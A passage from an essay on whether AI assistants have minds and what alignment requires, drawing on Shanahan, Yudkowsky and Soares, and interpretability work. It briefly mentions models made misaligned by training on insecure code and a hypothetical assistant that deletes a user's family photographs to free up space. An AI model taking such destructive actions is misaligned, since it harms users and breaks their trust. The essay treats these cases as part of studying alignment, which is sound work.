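Shanahan is more cautious than Marks and colleagues about treating an assistant as someone with a mind, although his work helped to inspire their account. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two co-authors imagine a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start. A newer model could settle on an object in its private reasoning, but otherwise there may be no fact about which object it meant until it writes the word.

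This makes it risky to talk about what an assistant "really" intends, as if there must be an intention to find. In "Simulacra as Conscious Exotica" (2024), Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein to argue that talk of consciousness belongs first to our dealings with creatures that share our world. He does not conclude that only humans can have minds, but to find out whether such talk suits a strange creature, we would have to arrange an encounter with it. A diver who offers an octopus a shell and watches it explore her glove has some evidence. Someone who exchanges only text with a model has much less, because the person and the model are not looking at or handling the same things.

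Shanahan's argument is about when it makes sense to speak of a mind, not how to make AI safe, but it suggests why a shared world would help with alignment. If a household robot throws away a letter that its owner had left on the table to answer, she can point to the letter and correct the robot. Such encounters would not reveal everything about it, however.

### Understanding, relying and being understood

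People want to understand an AI system, to predict it well enough to rely on it, and to have it understand them. These aims are easy to confuse, but we can achieve any one without the others. Most passengers can rely on a lift without understanding how it works or being understood by it. A man may understand exactly why his brother gambles and still be unable to predict whether he will repay a loan. A confidence trickster understands his victims well enough to deceive them, so they should not rely on him.

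For a narrow task, reliable prediction may be enough. A hospital that uses a network to sort scans can compare the network's answers with later diagnoses, without needing it to understand what patients hope for. But the hospital has to test the network under the conditions it will be used in. The models that learned from insecure code were predictable on the usual questions but failed when the questions looked like code.

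An assistant with broader powers also needs to understand us, because nobody can give it instructions for every case. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that understanding us would not be enough. An assistant could know that its user would hate to lose a folder of family photographs, and delete it anyway to free up space for a task. Developers therefore need evidence about what a system does with its knowledge of people, but ordinary tests cannot cover every situation it will meet.

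Understanding the system ourselves is most useful for catching problems that those tests miss. That understanding can be partial, and we don't have to share a life with the machine to get it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before their tests detected any misaligned answers. A developer who saw this during training could stop and look for the cause, even without knowing what the rest of the network was doing.
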